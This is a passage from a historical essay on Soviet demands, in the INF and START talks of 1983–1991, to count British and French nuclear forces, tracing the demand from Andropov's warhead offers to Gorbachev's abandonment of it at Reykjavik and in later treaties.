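| Warheads that can hit separate targets | 162 | 54 |
| All warheads, with two on each Polaris | 226 | 75 |
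| All warheads, with three on each Polaris | 290 | 96 |
| Warheads according to Andropov | More than 400 | At least 133 |

The two Polaris figures are for missiles with and without the new Chevaline front end. Andropov's figure, from the *Der Spiegel* interview, is much harder to explain. If each French missile had one warhead, the British missiles would have needed almost five warheads each for the total to exceed 400. The British government could not easily correct him because it refused to publish how many warheads it had.

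By Western counts, then, a switch to counting warheads would have required the Soviet Union to give up at least 66 of the 162 SS-20s it had proposed to keep. By Andropov's count, it could have been fewer than 30. A treaty would have needed an agreed figure for British warheads, and Britain was not taking part in the talks.

The unit of counting also affected how far ahead the Soviet Union appeared to be. Its 243 SS-20s in range of Western Europe outnumbered the British and French missiles by 3 to 2. They carried 729 warheads, which was 2.5 times the British and French total if each Polaris had three. The Soviet lead was 4.5 to 1 if only warheads that could hit separate targets counted. Moscow still claimed "rough parity" by including aircraft, saying that each side had about 1,000 medium-range missiles and planes.

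The comparison looked very different for the 1990s. If both countries carried out their plans, Britain would still have 64 missiles, and France would have 96 on six submarines as well as the 18 in silos, for a total of 178, only 16 more than in 1983. Schroeder estimated that Britain would have 512 warheads and that French submarines would carry 592. With one warhead on each silo missile, the total would be 1,122.

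A treaty that fixed both sides at 162 missiles would therefore have favoured the Soviet Union at first, because its 486 warheads would have faced no more than 290 British and French ones. By the mid-1990s, they would have faced more than twice their own number. If the treaty had instead let the Soviet Union match the allied warheads, it could have had 374 SS-20s by then, more than the roughly 360 it had in Europe and Asia at the end of 1983. Andropov's offer to count warheads was thus a concession in the 1980s that could have become a Soviet advantage in the 1990s. Time magazine asked when he made it whether he was trying to prevent Britain and France from modernising their forces.

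The number of Soviet missiles would have depended heavily on whether Andropov matched British and French missiles or warheads, but the American number was zero either way.

### The autumn offers

By then the United States had moved away from zero. In March 1983 Reagan proposed an interim agreement under which each superpower would have the same number of warheads on these missiles worldwide. American negotiators suggested a figure between 50 and 450. *INF* (1983), a British Foreign Office telegram, reports that in September Washington also offered to cut Pershing IIs in proportion to cruise missiles, and not to match in Europe every missile that the Soviet Union kept worldwide.

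Time's *A Soviet Walkout* reported that on 26 October Andropov offered to reduce the SS-20s in Europe to about 140 and to stop adding to the 117 in Asia. He still wanted NATO to cancel all of its new missiles. The figure of 140 appears to follow from his switch to counting warheads. That many SS-20s would have carried 420 warheads, in line with his earlier claim that Britain and France had more than 400.

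The United States then proposed the same number of SS-20s on different terms. On 14 November Reagan (1983) wrote to Thatcher that the United States would accept a limit of 420 warheads for each superpower, which he noted equalled 140 SS-20s. But his limit applied worldwide, while Andropov's applied only to Europe. Under Reagan's plan, the Soviet Union would have had 140 SS-20s in all and the United States could have deployed 420 warheads, compared with about 257 SS-20s and no US warheads under Andropov's.

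Reagan's offer was also less balanced than the equal limits suggest. To get down to 140 SS-20s, the Soviet Union would have had to remove about 220 of them, with 660 warheads, as well as its older missiles. The United States would have cancelled 152 of the 572 missiles it planned. The Soviet Union complained in a circular at the time that Washington was asking it to disarm unilaterally. That was false, but the Soviet Union would have made a much larger cut in existing weapons.

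At a dinner in Nitze's Geneva apartment on the evening of Andropov's October offer, Kvitsinsky asked why the Americans did not suggest equal reductions. He meant that the United States would cancel its 572 single-warhead missiles and the Soviet Union would remove 572 warheads from Europe. He said this would leave 120 SS-20s.

His figure is possible only if much of the Soviet cut came from older missiles. The 243 SS-20s carried 729 warheads, so removing 572 would have left 157, enough for 52 missiles. To keep 120 SS-20s, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 369 warheads from that force and the other 203 from older missiles, presumably SS-4s that it was already replacing.

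A few days later, at a reception in the Soviet embassy, Nitze asked whether the cut could be 472, so that the United States could have 100 missiles. Kvitsinsky replied, "No. It is 572 or nothing." Nitze told him that in that case the proposal was of no interest.

Kvitsinsky called late on 12 November and asked to meet the next day. In Geneva's Botanic Garden, he told Nitze that if the United States proposed equal cuts of 572, his government would accept. He added that Moscow would temporarily set aside its demand to count British and French forces. Nitze promised to pass on the message but warned that Washington would not turn a Soviet proposal into an American one.

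On 16 November Washington told Nitze to reject the proposal. Time reported that the next day Soviet ambassadors in five Western European capitals delivered letters attributing the idea to Nitze. He had feared this and had already persuaded Washington to warn its allies. On 19 November he accused the Soviet side of misrepresenting the conversation. Kvitsinsky insisted that the proposal was American, complained that someone had turned it into "a filthy thing", and left.

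*Information for Soviet Embassies on the Strategic Arms Reduction Negotiations* (1983), a confidential Soviet circular published by the Wilson Center, gives Moscow's account of the affair. The Wilson Center dates it 18 May, but it mentions the American figure of 420, so it must be from November. The circular attributes the plan to Nitze and says that the Soviet Union would have kept 122 to 127 SS-20s, a number it calls roughly equivalent to the missiles of NATO members other than the United States. It adds that other negotiations, perhaps those on strategic arms, could deal later with any increase in those countries' warheads.

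This makes the Soviet concession smaller than it first sounded. Moscow was offering to give up the principle of compensation, at least for a while, but it would have kept most of what the principle was meant to secure. A treaty on these terms would not have mentioned Britain or France, and Washington could have said it had given no compensation. But the Soviet Union would still have had enough SS-20s, by its own reckoning, to match British and French missiles, while the United States would have had no comparable missiles in Europe.

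### The strategic talks

Moscow took a different approach in START, the talks on strategic weapons that had begun in June 1982. In the December speech, Andropov offered to cut Soviet strategic missiles and bombers by more than a quarter, in line with the Soviet proposal for 1,800 on each side. He said the two states should have the same number. He also proposed fewer warheads, tight restrictions on new weapons and a freeze while the talks continued.

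In that part of the speech, he did not ask for extra weapons to offset British and French ones, although their 162 missiles would have equalled 9 per cent of a limit of 1,800. So in the same speech he asked to match British and French forces in Europe while accepting equality with the United States in strategic weapons. But he said that any later, larger cuts should take account of "the general strategic situation in the world", which left room to raise the matter again.

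Time reported that the Soviet proposal in START also depended on there being no new American missiles in NATO countries. This followed from the Soviet view that any weapon able to hit the Soviet Union was strategic. If both superpowers had cut to 1,800 and the United States had then put 572 missiles in Europe that were not counted under the limit, it would have added almost a third to the number of American weapons that could reach Soviet territory. Unlike the British and French missiles, which they outnumbered by more than three to one, the new American missiles were a problem that Washington could solve on its own.

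The strategic talks stopped soon after the INF talks and remained suspended for a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Arms control chronology* (1984) reports that the last session was on 8 December 1983 and that the Soviet side set no date for another. The decision came from Moscow and shocked the Soviet delegation. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* reports that the negotiators had recommended suspending only the INF talks. Viktor Karpov, the chief Soviet negotiator in START, told Rowny that his delegation would not return until the two sides had resolved the INF problem.

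### Why the talks failed

Moscow said it was leaving the INF talks because of the new American missiles in Europe. Britain announced the arrival of its first American cruise missiles on 15 November. The Soviet delegation could have walked out the next day, but, as Time noted, it agreed to another session on 23 November, the day after the West German parliament was due to vote on the missiles. The parliament approved them, and the session on the 23rd was the last and shortest of the talks. Nitze invited Kvitsinsky to make an opening statement, and Kvitsinsky read out his closing remarks.

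Andropov explained the decision in a statement on 24 November, which the Soviet representative sent to the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva (Issraelyan, 1983, *Letter dated 8 December 1983 addressed to the Chairman*). He blamed the American missiles and the governments that had accepted them, and did not mention the refusal to count British and French forces.

The Soviet demand for compensation for British and French forces was still a serious obstacle. It appeared in every official Soviet offer, and Reagan objected to it in his letter of 14 November about Andropov's latest terms. He also objected that the terms would preserve a Soviet monopoly of the missiles under negotiation, prevent NATO from deploying its own, and reject equal worldwide limits. If Moscow had dropped the demand, these other three objections would have remained.

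The informal conversations support this. In the Botanic Garden, Kvitsinsky offered to set the British and French forces aside, but the United States still refused because the offer would have left it with no missiles. Nitze had earlier asked about keeping 100 to test whether Moscow would accept any American missiles, and it would not. A 1983 American paper in the Reagan Library also judged that Moscow wanted to stop the deployment altogether and had little interest in reducing or delaying it.

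Kvitsinsky's offer may be a poor guide to what Moscow would have signed. He may have been trying to embarrass Nitze and influence the West German vote, and the letters that followed suggest that his government was at least ready to use the conversation that way. But the refusal to let the United States keep 100 missiles matches every official Soviet offer of the period, so the evidence for it does not depend on whether his message in the garden was sincere.

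Moscow's rejection of the walk in the woods formula is harder to fit with the idea that it cared above all about keeping American missiles out. The formula would have allowed 300 American cruise missiles but kept out the Pershing II, which Moscow feared more. If Kvitsinsky was right, the marshals rejected it because they wanted to keep their SS-20s, even if that meant a full American deployment. Perhaps they also thought that West European protests would stop the deployment anyway, so they had no need to compromise. In either case, the British and French missiles do not seem to have been the decisive problem.

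Washington shares some of the responsibility. It began with a proposal that its own defence secretary expected Moscow to reject, and Reagan turned down the July 1982 formula to keep the Pershing II. By November 1983 he had become much more flexible about the number of missiles and was willing to reduce the Pershing IIs as well. But he still insisted on the United States' right to as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and he would not delay the deployment. An offer of fewer American missiles than Soviet ones would have tested Moscow's position better than the zero option did. The closest thing to such an offer was Nitze's informal question about 100 missiles, which Kvitsinsky rejected at once.

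Both governments also had reason to wait. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that neither had enough incentive to compromise while it was uncertain whether Western Europe would accept the missiles. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls the talks "ritualized time-fillers". That seems too dismissive of Nitze, who risked his job for the July 1982 formula, but it fairly describes most of the official offers. As long as Moscow thought the West German parliament might block the missiles, it had little reason to sign a treaty that allowed any of them.

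The evidence therefore suggests that the talks failed mainly over the American missiles. The British and French forces were a further obstacle, but the talks never got far enough to test whether they would have prevented an agreement. If Moscow had accepted some American missiles and still asked for compensation for the British and French ones, Reagan's rule against compensation might well have prevented a deal. The allied missiles mattered mainly because they gave Moscow a reason to keep its own missiles while the United States had none. Without them, Andropov would have had to justify his 162 SS-20s by pointing to American aircraft, or accept zero missiles on both sides.

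In his statement of 24 November, Andropov ended the Soviet freeze on missiles in the European part of the country. He also announced that the Soviet Union would speed up preparations to place shorter-range missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and would pose a matching threat to the United States with weapons at sea. He said his earlier offers would become valid again if NATO returned to the situation before the deployment. He set no condition about the British and French forces, though the earlier offers had all counted them.

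## How the demand was dropped, 1985–1991

In November 1983 Andropov had demanded that NATO withdraw its new missiles. NATO did not, but the Soviet Union returned to Geneva anyway. New talks on strategic weapons, intermediate-range weapons and weapons in space opened in March 1985, the same week Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Over the next nineteen months he gave up, in stages, the demand to count British and French weapons. He first raised it with London and Paris instead of Washington, then demanded only that the two countries not build up their forces, and finally dropped it.

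The United States had proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles since 1981. At the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Moscow accepted zero for Europe and, in the same offer, dropped its demand to count British and French forces. Zubenko mistakenly writes that Gorbachev stopped pressing the demand after the United States accepted a "zero-zero" proposal.

### The offer to London and Paris

On 3 October 1985, during a visit to Paris, Gorbachev offered to negotiate directly with France and Britain. They would limit their nuclear forces, and he would cut the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe. He said the two forces were "growing rapidly and we can no longer ignore it" (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Offers Talks to U.S. Allies*, 1985).

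Andropov had wanted the United States to offset its allies' missiles by giving up its own. Gorbachev now took the matter up directly with Britain and France. This answered both the American objection that Washington could not bargain with weapons it did not control and Mitterrand's complaint that others were discussing French submarines without France. Reagan said it would be arrogant for the United States to negotiate on its allies' behalf, and he dismissed the idea that separate talks would split the alliance.

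A British spokesman replied coolly that the superpowers should reach an agreement first. Mitterrand, who had long taken the same view, turned the offer down when he appeared with Gorbachev the next day. Both governments were keeping to the conditions they had set in 1983.

Britain and France also had little to gain from such talks. The Los Angeles Times estimated that each had about 150 warheads and expected the two together to have more than 1,200 within ten years. A limit agreed in 1985 would have come just before an expected fourfold increase. Moscow could have scrapped some of its 243 SS-20s in Europe and covered the same targets with intercontinental missiles, but Britain had no substitute for its submarine missiles.

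Gorbachev had not yet abandoned the old Soviet definition of a strategic weapon. That week he also proposed that each superpower halve its weapons that could reach the other's territory. The wording seemed to include American missiles in Europe but not the SS-20s.

### The plan of January 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that all the nuclear powers abolish their weapons by the end of the century. Savranskaya and Blanton explain in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the plan came from the Soviet General Staff. Its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had a small group draft it in 1985 with help from Kornienko, the diplomat who thought the Soviet Union might one day have to confront all four other nuclear powers at once.

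In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic weapons and eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe. Britain and France would promise not to build up their forces, and the United States would promise not to supply strategic or medium-range missiles to other countries. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals. The last weapons would be eliminated in a final stage beginning in 1995.

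Under this plan Britain and France could keep their existing missiles through the first stage, while the Soviet Union gave up every SS-20 in Europe. Andropov had said in 1983 that such an outcome would leave his country "disarmed". Rowny, the American negotiator, recalled in his interview with the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that leaving out British and French missiles would have been "a monumental breakthrough" if it had come to pass.

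The remaining conditions were still severe. Moscow had stopped asking for missiles to match the growth of the British and French forces, but it now asked the two countries not to expand them. A ban on American supplies would have stopped Britain from buying Trident to replace its ageing Polaris missiles, and the conditions could have left it with no working missiles within a decade or so. France built its own missiles, but it would have had to stop fitting the new six-warhead type.

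The plan's drafters did not expect the West to accept it. General Viktor Starodubov, one of the Soviet experts, later wrote that Akhromeyev saw an advantage even if the West did accept, because the Soviet Union would keep its lead in conventional forces. Gorbachev took the plan more seriously, and he had little reason to want a precise count of British submarines because he did not fear an attack. His adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary on 18 January that Gorbachev was ready to take the risk because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally".

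Reagan was also more interested than most of his officials, but his reply of 22 February took up only the intermediate-range missiles.

### Reykjavik

By the summer of 1986 the Geneva talks were moving slowly, and Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting with Reagan. Akhromeyev, Kornienko and another diplomat, Yuli Vorontsov, drafted the Soviet position. Chernyaev thought their draft too timid to surprise Reagan. According to Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, Chernyaev advised Gorbachev to propose eliminating all medium-range missiles in Europe and to set aside the question of British and French forces. Gorbachev rejected the draft and adopted most of this advice.

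Gorbachev defended the change to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 8 October. According to the summary of the session in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006), he suggested concessions on both intermediate-range missiles and French and British weapons. In extracts later published by *Der Spiegel* and reprinted by National Review, he told his colleagues that the arms race was overloading the economy and that "we can no longer treat our security from a purely arithmetical standpoint". Gromyko objected to a 180-degree turn, but he called the deployment of the SS-20 a major error.

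Moscow had always sought compensation for British and French forces to make the numbers of weapons balance, but Gorbachev told the Politburo that this was no longer worth insisting on. If Moscow refused to retreat on questions where it had long stood firm, he said, it would lose "the main thing", which was to prevent a new stage in the arms race.

The new stage Gorbachev feared was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against missiles, partly in space. At Reykjavik on 11 October he therefore offered Reagan a package. The superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove all their medium-range missiles from Europe, without counting British and French forces. In return, the United States would stay in the 1972 treaty on missile defences for ten years and keep its work on SDI in the laboratory. In an account reprinted by the Pacific Tribune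 (1986), Gorbachev said he also offered to freeze missiles with ranges under 1,000 km and to open talks on the Soviet missiles in Asia.

Reagan concentrated on Asia. In the State Department's record of the afternoon meeting, he told Gorbachev he was disappointed by the Soviet position on intermediate-range forces, because a recent letter had led him to expect a formula for the Asian missiles. By the next day they had one. Each side would have no such missiles in Europe and 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. (Newspapers at the time reported 100 missiles. For the Soviet Union, 100 warheads meant only 33 SS-20s.)

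The summit then failed over SDI, so none of this took effect. But Gorbachev told reporters afterwards that Moscow had been prepared to stop counting French and British missiles (Los Angeles Times, 1986). That made the demand hard to revive, because anyone in Western Europe could now ask why Moscow needed something it had been willing to do without.

Gorbachev wanted limits on SDI in return for dropping the demand, much as Brezhnev had traded his 200 extra launchers in 1974 for freedom to put multiple warheads on heavy missiles. Two days after the 1986 summit, he insisted to the Politburo that his offers were a single package and that there should be no "Foreign Ministry tricks" to separate them. The notes of the meeting, the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), show that two of his colleagues had considered a separate deal on the missiles in Europe.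 Yegor Ligachev, the second-ranking party secretary, had wondered why Moscow should not make one if those missiles were especially dangerous. He decided against it because "Europe would slip away", by which he presumably meant that West Europeans would lose interest in opposing SDI. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, had also found a separate deal attractive at first.

Gromyko told the meeting that the leadership had weighed its concessions like gold nuggets. The notes do not show anyone asking to withdraw the concession on British and French nuclear forces.

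### The Politburo meeting of 26 February 1987

By the following winter Gorbachev was less afraid of SDI, as Soviet scientists had told him it would probably not work. The Geneva talks were stuck, and on 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a memorandum urging him to "untie the package". According to the National Security Archive (2019), Yakovlev argued mainly from American politics. A scandal over arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, so Moscow had to make a large move soon if it wanted any agreement with him.

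The Politburo met the next day. The surviving notes, published as the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), are brief, and it is not always clear what a speaker was answering. Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he called this a step backwards. Ligachev, who had changed his mind since October, said that cutting the medium-range missiles would win over public opinion at once without weakening Soviet defences. Gorbachev hesitated, saying that Moscow needed the SS-20s to delay SDI.

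Marshal Sergei Sokolov, the defence minister, then reminded the meeting of the French and British missiles. Gorbachev replied that Sokolov was losing the political perspective. "There will be no war with Britain or France," he said. "It is not possible." He added that removing the medium-range missiles "would change absolutely nothing here".

The second argument in Gorbachev's reply does not depend on the first. Even if the Soviet Union had expected a war with Britain, it would not have needed SS-20s to fight one, because its intercontinental missiles could hit London too. The Soviet case for compensation had treated the SS-20s as the counterweight to British and French missiles, but Gorbachev was saying that the two had never had much to do with each other.

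Sokolov did not persist, and by the end of the meeting he was among those in favour. Gorbachev asked whether Moscow could trade the missiles for a settlement in Afghanistan. Dobrynin, by then a party secretary, told him it could not. On 28 February Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would sign a separate agreement on medium-range missiles in Europe. He had dropped the demand to count British and French forces in order to get limits on SDI, and he was now willing to sign without those limits.

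Timing also played a part. The Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing on 26 February, the day of the Politburo meeting, after a pause of a year and a half. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, wanted a popular announcement to make up for it.

### Why zero left nothing to enlarge

Compensation raises the number of missiles one party may keep, so it cannot be part of a treaty that abolishes the missiles on both sides.

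A limit of zero could settle the Soviet demand to count British and French forces only if Moscow accepted that limit for itself. Andropov had earlier proposed zero for the United States while keeping 162 Soviet missiles. Once Moscow accepted zero too, the negotiators no longer had to choose between counting missiles and counting warheads, guess how many warheads Britain put on each Polaris missile, or decide what would happen when Trident arrived.

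Zero also made sense because the treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, and Britain and France had very few of those. Most of the British and French missiles Andropov had counted were on submarines, and only the 18 in French silos were at all like the SS-20. To keep some SS-20s as an offset to British and French forces, Moscow would have had to claim the right to a weapon that the United States had given up and Britain did not have.

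For nine months after Reykjavik, the two sides discussed a slightly different deal, under which each could have kept 100 warheads outside Europe. Moscow could have asked for 150 but did not, and in April 1987 it moved further towards the American view. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, insisted in Moscow that the United States must have the right to match Soviet shorter-range missiles, although it had none deployed. Gorbachev objected because he was ready to scrap the Soviet ones, but the National Security Archive counts his acceptance of the American principle of equality among the meeting's breakthroughs. NATO had demanded equality in 1979.

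In July Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads in Asia and also agreed to abolish missiles with ranges down to 500 km, an arrangement known as the global double zero. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

Britain appears in the treaty only as one of the countries where the United States kept its cruise missiles. Soviet inspectors could visit the American bases there but had no right to inspect British submarines. The treaty forbade both parties to take on international obligations that conflicted with it, but it did not stop Washington from helping its allies with other weapons.

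Soviet officers complained bitterly about the treaty, but their main grievance was the Oka, a new missile that NATO called the SS-23, and they hardly mentioned the British and French missiles. Moscow gave the Oka's range as 400 km, below the treaty's threshold, but Gorbachev still agreed to scrap all 239. Savranskaya and Blanton found that he and Shevardnadze did so without consulting the military, and that Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". Sokolov lost his post at the end of May 1987, after a West German amateur pilot flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square.

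### The West German Pershings

One third-party force, the West German air force's 72 Pershing IA missiles, nearly held up the INF Treaty. These missiles were older than the American Pershing II and had a range of about 740 km. They did not matter while the talks dealt only with longer-range missiles, but once the two sides agreed to extend the ban to missiles with ranges down to 500 km, the Soviet Union objected to leaving them in place.

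Washington answered that it did not negotiate over an ally's weapons. That argument was weaker for West Germany's Pershing IA missiles than for British or French forces. West Germany owned the missiles, but the United States had custody of their nuclear warheads, and only an American president could release them for use. A British prime minister could fire a Polaris without American approval. If the treaty had ignored the Pershing IAs, American warheads would have remained in West Germany on missiles of a range that the superpowers had just abolished for themselves.

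Moscow also had reason to worry about transfers. In June 1987 the Pentagon proposed converting American Pershing IIs into a shorter-range version, the Pershing IB, and transferring them to West Germany. The United States would have met its obligation to give up its Pershing IIs partly by turning some of them into German missiles outside the treaty. An American directive on shorter-range missiles that month did not settle the dispute over the status of the German Pershings. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 9 July that including missiles such as the Oka in the treaty would "deliver a blow" to the Pershing IB.

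Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, ended the dispute on 26 August. He announced that West Germany would scrap its Pershing IAs once the American and Soviet missiles were gone, provided the superpowers ratified their treaty and kept to its timetable. Savranskaya and Blanton place this decision before the Politburo meeting of 9 July, but it came seven weeks after that meeting. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had privately appealed to Kohl to make this commitment.

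The Soviet Union still wanted a written American promise to destroy the warheads. A White House staff paper of 5 September set out the reply. The United States would keep refusing to negotiate about an ally's weapons, but would assure Moscow that it would not reuse the warheads in another form. West Germany took responsibility for the missiles and the United States for their warheads, so the treaty needed no article on German forces.

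Kohl's promise resembled the conditions that Britain and France had set in 1983, in that the superpowers had to act first. But Kohl specified when he would act, while Britain and France had never said how large the superpowers' cuts would have to be. Kohl also had much less to lose, because the Pershing IAs were ageing and West Germany could not fire them with nuclear warheads on its own and had never depended on them for its survival. Neither Thatcher nor Mitterrand could have made a similar offer without giving up their country's nuclear deterrent.

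Missiles held by Soviet allies also became an issue. In 1990 it emerged that Moscow had supplied SS-23s to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before it signed the treaty, and had not told the Americans. Moscow answered that the missiles belonged to its allies, so the treaty did not cover them, much as Washington had argued about the Pershing IAs.

### START I and the sale of Trident

The strategic talks took until 1991. At Reykjavik the two leaders had already agreed to limit each superpower to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers, and the treaty that Gorbachev and President George Bush signed on 31 July 1991 kept those limits. British and French forces did not count towards either figure, because the limits applied to "each Party" and the only parties were the United States and the Soviet Union.

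The problem of transfers remained, and it was more pressing than in the 1970s because Britain was about to receive its first Trident II missiles. Article XVI addresses it by barring both parties from taking on international obligations that conflict with the treaty. In the first agreed statement attached to the treaty, both parties also promise not to transfer strategic weapons covered by its limits to third states, but they exempt "patterns of cooperation" in strategic weapons that already existed when they signed.

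The sale of Trident to Britain was the obvious case, though the wording does not name Britain. In 1979 the British had relied on an American interpretation of SALT II's non-circumvention clause, and the Soviet Union had never accepted that interpretation. Now the Soviet Union had agreed in writing that existing cooperation could continue.

In START I, Moscow also gained a ban on transferring strategic missiles to other countries, which it had requested in SALT II and the United States had refused. The ban allowed the United States to keep supplying Britain, the only sale that mattered at the time. But it could not start selling Tridents to West Germany, Italy, or even France, which had never bought American strategic missiles. The ban therefore protected the Soviet Union from new nuclear forces built with American missiles, while still letting Britain's force grow as planned.

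In SALT I, Semenov had formally claimed a Soviet right to more submarines if America's allies built more. The best-known Soviet reservation to START I was about missile defences instead. On 13 June 1991 the Soviet side declared that the treaty could work only if both countries kept to the 1972 treaty on such defences, and that an American withdrawal from that treaty could justify a Soviet withdrawal from START. Moscow had stopped linking missile defence to the missiles in Europe, but still linked it to strategic weapons. In the declaration, it claimed no similar right to withdraw if British and French forces grew. It could still have invoked the general clause that let either party leave if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

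### Why Moscow gave way

Historians and participants have offered several reasons for the retreat. The Soviet records do not support them equally.

Gorbachev's view of the threat is the best documented, because his defence minister asked him directly about the British and French missiles and he replied that war with those countries was impossible. He said this four months after dropping the demand at Reykjavik, so he may have been justifying the decision after the fact. But Chernyaev's diary entry of January 1986 suggests that he already held this view. It is harder to reconcile with his speech in Paris in October 1985, when he said that Moscow could no longer ignore the two forces. British and French plans did not change between the speech and the summit, so either he changed his mind in those twelve months or he was repeating an inherited position in Paris.

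Gorbachev hoped to get the Pershing II missiles removed. He told The Moscow Times (2012) that deploying the SS-20s had been a mistake because it had let the United States put missiles within five minutes of Moscow, "like holding a gun to our head". Memories after 25 years deserve some caution, but he had used almost the same image while preparing for a summit with Reagan. Western assurances that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow never convinced Soviet leaders, whose decisions depended on what they believed the missile could do.

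The Pershing II also helps to explain why Moscow accepted in 1987 what it had refused in 1981. Under Reagan's first zero option, the Soviet Union would have given up deployed missiles in return for the United States cancelling a planned deployment. By 1987 the American missiles were in place, and the Soviet Union could remove them only by treaty. Cuts to British or French forces would not have removed them. If Gorbachev had kept insisting on SS-20s to offset those forces, the Pershings would probably have stayed, since Washington had always rejected such compensation.

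Economic pressure is well documented but explains less about why the demand was dropped. Gorbachev told the Politburo before Reykjavik that the Soviet Union could not afford another round of the arms race, in which "we will lose, because now for us that race is already at the limit". This explains why he was in a hurry to reach some agreement, but not why he chose this concession, since dropping the demand to count British and French forces saved no money. He was also not planning to cut military spending immediately. After the summit he told the Politburo that "we should not touch the allocations for defense".

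The allies' firmness helped end the demand, but only once a Soviet leader wanted an agreement more than his predecessors had. London and Paris had turned down every approach, and Washington had supported them since 1969, so any Soviet leader who wanted a treaty had to drop the demand or find a way round it. Brezhnev and Andropov faced the same refusal and kept the demand alive. Gorbachev tried a way round it in October 1985, which failed at once. Before Reykjavik he told his officials to draft a position that took American interests into account.

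Public opinion deserves more weight than it usually gets in explanations of why the demand was dropped. In both Politburo meetings, speakers kept returning to how an offer would look in Western Europe. A demand for missiles to match Britain's and France's was hard to explain to West Germans, who would have lived within their range. Ligachev thought a proposal to remove every such missile from Europe, which was easy to explain, would win support immediately.

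British and French forces were a larger fraction of the permitted total when Moscow stopped asking for compensation than when it first asked, so the explanation that fits worst is that START's ceilings were high enough to make those forces unimportant. Zubenko concludes that Moscow allowed for the British and French arsenals when it calculated the START ceilings, as she thinks it had in SALT II. But an equal ceiling gives neither side anything extra, and the START ceilings were lower than the earlier ones. The 112 allied missiles that Kissinger counted at the time of Vladivostok equalled less than 5 per cent of the limit agreed there. The 178 that Britain and France planned for the 1990s equalled 11 per cent of START's limit of 1,600, and the 1,122 warheads that Schroeder expected them to carry equalled almost 19 per cent of its limit of 6,000. The real warhead share was lower, because some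 of those warheads were years away and START's counting rules let both superpowers keep more bomber weapons than the figure of 6,000 suggests.

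## Security concern or bargaining lever? How much the two arsenals weighed

The Soviet Union dropped the demand while the British and French forces were growing, so it may never have feared them much. Soviet leaders may have seen a real danger in British and French missiles that could destroy Moscow, and wanted a treaty to take them into account. Or they may have used those missiles mainly as leverage to keep American missiles out of Europe, divide NATO or win concessions on other weapons.

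Some of the best evidence that the Soviet concern was real comes from Kissinger. In a private memorandum to Ford, which Zubenko quotes, he wrote that Moscow could hardly ignore British and French submarine missiles, since they were "clearly no threat to us but a threat to them". He had no reason to overstate the Soviet case to his own president.

The best evidence that Moscow used the British and French arsenals as a bargaining lever is Zubenko's observation that Soviet negotiators largely stopped raising them once the leaders had settled the main terms, at Vladivostok for SALT and at Reykjavik for the INF talks. She concludes that the Soviet Union "likely" used the two arsenals as leverage. Her study also lends some support to the security explanation, because she writes that Soviet concerns became more justified as the allied forces improved.

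### The share of the ceiling

The third-party share is the allied forces divided by the ceiling, with both counted in the same unit. It is a rough measure of military weight.

| Limit | British and French weapons | Ceiling for each party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | 80 submarine missiles | 1,710 American or 2,358 Soviet missile launchers | 4.7% or 3.4% |
| SALT II, 1979 | 128 submarine missiles | 2,250 missile launchers and bombers | 5.7% |
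| Andropov's INF offer, 1982 | 162 missiles on land and at sea | 162 missiles | 100% |
| START I, 1991 | 160 submarine missiles | 1,600 missiles and bombers | 10% |
| New START, by launchers | 128 submarine tubes | 800 launchers and bombers | 16% |
| New START, by warheads | About 420 warheads | 1,550 warheads | 27% |

The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. For the earlier treaties, the table counts the submarine missiles that Britain and France had in service when the superpowers signed. It leaves out allied bombers, and it includes the 18 French silo missiles only for the INF offer, because Moscow counted them there. Adding those 18 missiles to SALT or START I would raise the share by about one percentage point. SALT I has two shares because its ceilings for the two superpowers were unequal.

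The warhead figure for New START adds Britain's declared limit of 120 operational warheads in the 2010s to a French total of about 300. It is probably too high, because it treats every French warhead as deployed and because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

Under SALT II, counting the allied missiles would have reduced the US allowance by about one launcher in 18. The share looks larger if the count covers only submarines, as Semenov's did in 1972. The 144 launchers he attributed to Britain and France equalled 15 per cent of the 950 that the Soviet Union could have at sea, but only 6 per cent of its total on land and at sea.

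The 162 British and French missiles filled the whole of Andropov's proposed ceiling, but they equalled only 6 per cent of the 2,715 strategic missiles and bombers that the British government attributed to the Soviet Union in 1984. Almost any ceiling in the INF talks would have made the allies' forces look large, because the talks left out the superpowers' strategic weapons. Moscow's earlier proposal counted about 250 British and French missiles and aircraft against a ceiling of 300, or 83 per cent of it.

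After the Cold War, British and French forces grew as a share of the treaty limits because the limits fell. The two countries had 32 fewer submarine tubes under New START than in 1991, but the limit on launchers was half as high. The share also depended on what was counted. Britain decided in 2010 to put no more than eight missiles on each submarine, and France kept only three sets of 16 missiles for its four submarines. That makes 80 missiles, or 11 per cent of the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed. Depending on the unit, a Russian negotiator could cite 27 per cent and a British one 11 per cent for the same forces.

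### What the share leaves out

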